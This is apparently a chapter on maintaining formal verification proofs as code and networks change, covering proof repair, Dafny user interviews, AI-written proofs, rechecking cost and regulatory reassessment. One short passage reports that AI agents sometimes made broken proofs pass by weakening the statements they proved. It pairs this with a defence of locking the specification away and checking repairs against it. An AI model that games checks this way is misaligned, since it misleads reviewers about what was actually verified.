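Many repairs are tedious but not difficult, because the reason the theorem is true hasn't changed. The computer scientist Talia Ringer built tools to automate these repairs. With a 2018 tool, an engineer repairs one broken proof by hand, and the tool extracts the underlying fix and tries to apply it to similar proofs.

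A later tool, which Ringer and colleagues published in 2021, handles changes in how a program represents its data. Suppose a bank stores each account as a pair, with the account number first and the balance second, and a programmer swaps the order. Every proof that mentions the first item may break, even though the pair holds the same information. If the engineer shows that each old pair corresponds to exactly one new pair and vice versa, the tool can translate the old proofs. If the programmer drops the balance instead, no such correspondence exists, and someone has to decide how to restate the theorems.

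When a verifier relies on a solver, its proofs can break even though nothing relevant has changed. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, a programming language that works this way. One user described a solver that couldn't show a result was non-negative until somebody added a hint that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative.

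Proofs that depend on a solver's heuristics can fail after a trivial change. One user added a single item to the program's state, and all the proofs stopped working. Others had proofs fail after they updated Dafny or its solver, or moved to a different computer. One project needed a month of restructuring to recover. Three of the 14 users hadn't had this problem, probably because their proofs were simple.

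The users' main remedy was to rely less on automation. They broke proofs into small steps and hid irrelevant facts from the solver, so that it had little searching to do. This makes proofs longer and more tedious to write, which matters less when an AI writes them.

However, several of the interviewed users said that formal specifications had made their programs *easier* to change. When a proof failed, they could see which behaviour a change had affected, and they tried optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. This benefit came only after they had verified and deployed a first version. Mugnier and colleagues found their participants through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and referrals, and all the participants had worked on a sizeable Dafny project. People who tried Dafny and gave up might report different experiences.

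### What AI has changed

AI agents helped prove the xv6 theorem in 102 days, verified part of Signal in four weeks and proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. These times cover only the first proof, not later repairs. But they suggest an upper limit on repair time, because an AI that can't repair an old proof can start again. If a new proof takes four weeks, a developer who releases a new version every three months has time for one with each release. A developer who releases every week needs to repair the existing proof instead, which should usually be much quicker because most of the old lemmas still hold.

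Language models are well suited to repairing proofs because a proof assistant reports where a proof failed. In 2023 Ringer and three colleagues showed that their system, Baldur, could prove more theorems if its model saw the failed attempt and the error message. Agents now repeat this many times without human intervention. In one case in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a Claude agent pointed out an error in another's planned proof. The second agent checked, agreed and abandoned the plan, but noted that the statement might still be true.

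AI hasn't made it easy to predict how long a proof will take. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving one major theorem, but they finished that evening.

An AI can also make a broken proof work again by weakening what it proves, as Specula's agents sometimes did with their models. Developers can prevent this by storing the specification where the AI can't change it and using a tool such as comparator to check the repaired proof against it. This works for an optimisation, which shouldn't change the specification. If the change adds a feature, the specification has to change too, and somebody has to judge whether the new specification is right.

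Rewriting old code has become easier as well. In the 1970s, a UCLA project simplified an operating system to make its proof easier, which made the system about ten times slower. The seL4 team avoided such a slowdown but still made 54 changes to the C code just to make it easier to verify. AI agents can now translate large amounts of code. For example, Andrews and Zhang's agents copied parts of Python's interpreter into Lean.

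Some tools translate code without AI. In 2024, Fromherz and Protzenko described a method for translating a subset of C into safe Rust, a form of Rust whose rules prevent most memory errors. They used it to produce an 80,000-line cryptographic library. However, the C code they translated came from projects that had already verified it, so it was far tidier than most old software.

After a translation, someone has to check whether the new program behaves like the old one. One of the Dafny users replaced an existing system with a verified version and tested it extensively with random inputs. The team then ran both versions side by side on real requests for months and found seven or eight more differences. A proof can't settle such differences, because customers may depend on behavior that the specification treats as a mistake. Anthropic and Theorem avoided the problem by proving theorems about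 the machine code of existing libraries, so nobody had to rewrite them.

### Running the Fermat check again

Buzzard's check of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how slow rechecking can be. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof compiled and Comparator accepted it, but compiling took nearly 20 times as long as for Lean's main mathematical library, even on the machine that Anthropic lent him. Lean could also be sluggish when he moved between files, so Anthropic gave him web pages for browsing the proof.

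People may have to recheck a proof even if the theorem never changes. When Lean's developers fix a soundness bug, a careful user will want to check that older proofs still pass. New versions of Lean and its library may also change definitions that the proof depends on. Mathematicians can avoid this by keeping the old versions, but a company can't do that with software that needs security updates.

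A proof's organisation affects how much of it people have to recheck. Claude worked on Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build it. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files in the Fermat proof. Half of them have 63 lines or fewer, probably because Prove2Me gives each significant theorem its own file. The platform also keeps statements separate from proofs.

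Suppose theorem C relies on theorem B, which relies on theorem A. If an agent finds a new proof of A without changing A's statement, a checker needs to check only the new proof, because B relies on A's statement, not its proof. If A's statement changes, the proof of B may fail, and then the proof of C. A system that tracks these dependencies can automatically find the affected theorems and leave the rest alone. The seL4 team has long done something similar, with software that checks the proofs after every code change and identifies the parts that need repair.

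Running a checker takes little human effort, and a company can do it overnight. The expense matters more to outside users and regulators, who may need a machine like Buzzard's for every release.

### Retrained networks

Retraining a neural network changes its weights, and a proof about the network uses those weights at every step. The two-unit network from the previous section shows what happens. It computed ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and the proof showed that its output stays below 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Suppose retraining changes it to

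1.1 × ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

The largest output is now 1.1, so the claim is still true. But the old proof includes the step that the first term is at most 1, which is now false. If retraining had produced 1.6 instead of 1.1, the claim itself would have been false. Nobody can tell which has happened without redoing some of the work.

The verifier can still reuse the way it divided the problem into cases. Starting from scratch, it would first try the whole range and get an upper bound of 1.1 + 1 = 2.1, which is too high. It would then split the range at zero and find bounds of 1.1 and 1, which are low enough. If it reuses the earlier split, it can start with the two cases and skip the failed attempt.

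The saving grows with the number of cases. If a verifier splits cases in two until it has *n* that it can prove, it makes 2*n* − 1 attempts, of which *n* − 1 fail. Starting with the final cases takes only *n* attempts, so eight cases need 8 attempts instead of 15. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare et al., 2023) combines this idea with two others. Its verifier drops old splits that hardly helped, and it uses results from the first network to choose better splits for the second.

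On average, this made verification 2.4 times faster for networks that classify small images and 3.8 times faster for networks that advise aircraft how to turn. All these networks were tiny by current standards, and the best verifier now often handles the aircraft networks in seconds. Reusing earlier work is therefore most valuable for larger networks, where each proof can still take a long time.

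The changes in these experiments were also small. A typical change was quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the network runs faster. Quantisation keeps the network's structure, and each unit does nearly the same job as before. But if a developer trains a new network from a different random start, its seventh unit may do something quite different from the old seventh unit, and the old splits may be useless.

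Ugare and other colleagues later applied the idea to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. This works on much larger networks, including an image classifier they tested with about 25 million parameters. They made certification a few times faster after small changes to a network. But the guarantee is statistical, because it comes from a sample of noisy copies, and it applies to the combined answer rather than the original network's answer.

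Large language models have no proofs about the whole network to reuse, although proofs about the software around a model remain valid when the model is retrained.

### How long the reading takes

Suppose a verified program has 6.5 million lines of proof, about as many as one count of AlphaProof Code's work on Signal. Suppose also that people have to trust 26,000 lines of specifications, models and assumptions. If a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, reading them all takes

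26,000 / 200 = 130 hours,

or a little over three weeks of full-time work. Making the proof cheaper, or even free, wouldn't change this. The checker has still saved an enormous amount of reading, because going through the whole proof at the same speed would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 years.

The reading speed is only an assumption. A reviewer who read 50 lines of difficult definitions an hour would need 520 hours, and two independent reviewers would need 1,040 hours in total. A reviewer can also read a line without noticing what is wrong with it.

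The same calculation gives estimates of the reading time for some real statements. The roughly 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups would take 28 hours to read. According to Xena, the file with that statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, which would take at least 1,250 hours. So it is very useful to know which lines affect a theorem's meaning and which belong only to its proof.

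A change rarely requires people to read everything again. If they release *k* versions a year, and each one reopens a fraction *f* of *N* trusted lines, reading at *r* lines an hour takes

*k* × *f* × *N* / *r* hours a year.

For a program with 26,000 trusted lines and a release every week, this gives:

| Share of trusted lines reopened | Hours per release | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6 | 135 |
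| 20% | 26 | 1,352 |
| 100% | 130 | 6,760 |

One reviewer could easily handle the workload in the first row alongside other duties. The workload in the last row would keep more than three people busy all year, and they would probably become careless long before it ended.

After an optimisation that leaves the specification and assumptions unchanged, reviewers may not need to recheck any trusted lines. For a new feature, they need to check its specification and whatever refers to it. Changing a basic definition, such as what counts as a user's permission, can mean rechecking every rule that contains the term, even though the text of those rules hasn't changed.

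Reviewers can't find everything they need to reread by comparing the old text with the new. When the engineer fits a cheaper sensor to the insulin pump, the assumption that the sensor's error is at most 15 mg/dL may become false even though its wording in the file hasn't changed. One of the Dafny users described a similar mistake, in which programmers had changed some outside code but not the description of it that the proof relied on. The verifier couldn't detect the mismatch because it assumed the description was correct.

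Verification can also make each review longer. Three of the Dafny users complained about the size of their reviews, since one change could affect the specification, the code with its proof, and the Java or other code that Dafny generated from it. They mostly skipped the proofs and focused on the specifications. One suggested a tool that would hide everything except the code that runs. A similar tool could show reviewers only the trusted lines that a change affects.

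AI can do some of the rereading. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used one AI agent to compare parts of the proof with the mathematical papers it was based on, and a second to challenge the first one's report. Some statements matched closely, and others covered only the special case the proof needed. Asher couldn't settle every comparison, but none of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error.

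Asher compared one fixed version of the code, and an AI could repeat such a comparison with little effort after each change. This should save people a lot of time, because they could concentrate on the differences the agents report. But if both agents miss the same misstated theorem, a person who reads only their reports would miss it too.

### When the law requires a new assessment

Regulators don't expect developers to start again after every change. US aviation rules classify a change to an aircraft's design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major and need closer scrutiny. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must work out what a change affects and verify those parts again. This includes changes to the compiler or processor, which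 can also invalidate a proof about the old system.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider described in advance and that were part of the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

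A company that sells software for ranking job applicants and retrains it every month therefore has a good reason to describe that retraining in its first assessment and set limits on how much the results may change. If it states some of those limits formally, and the network is small enough, a verifier could check each month's version against them. The company would still have to justify the limits to its assessors.
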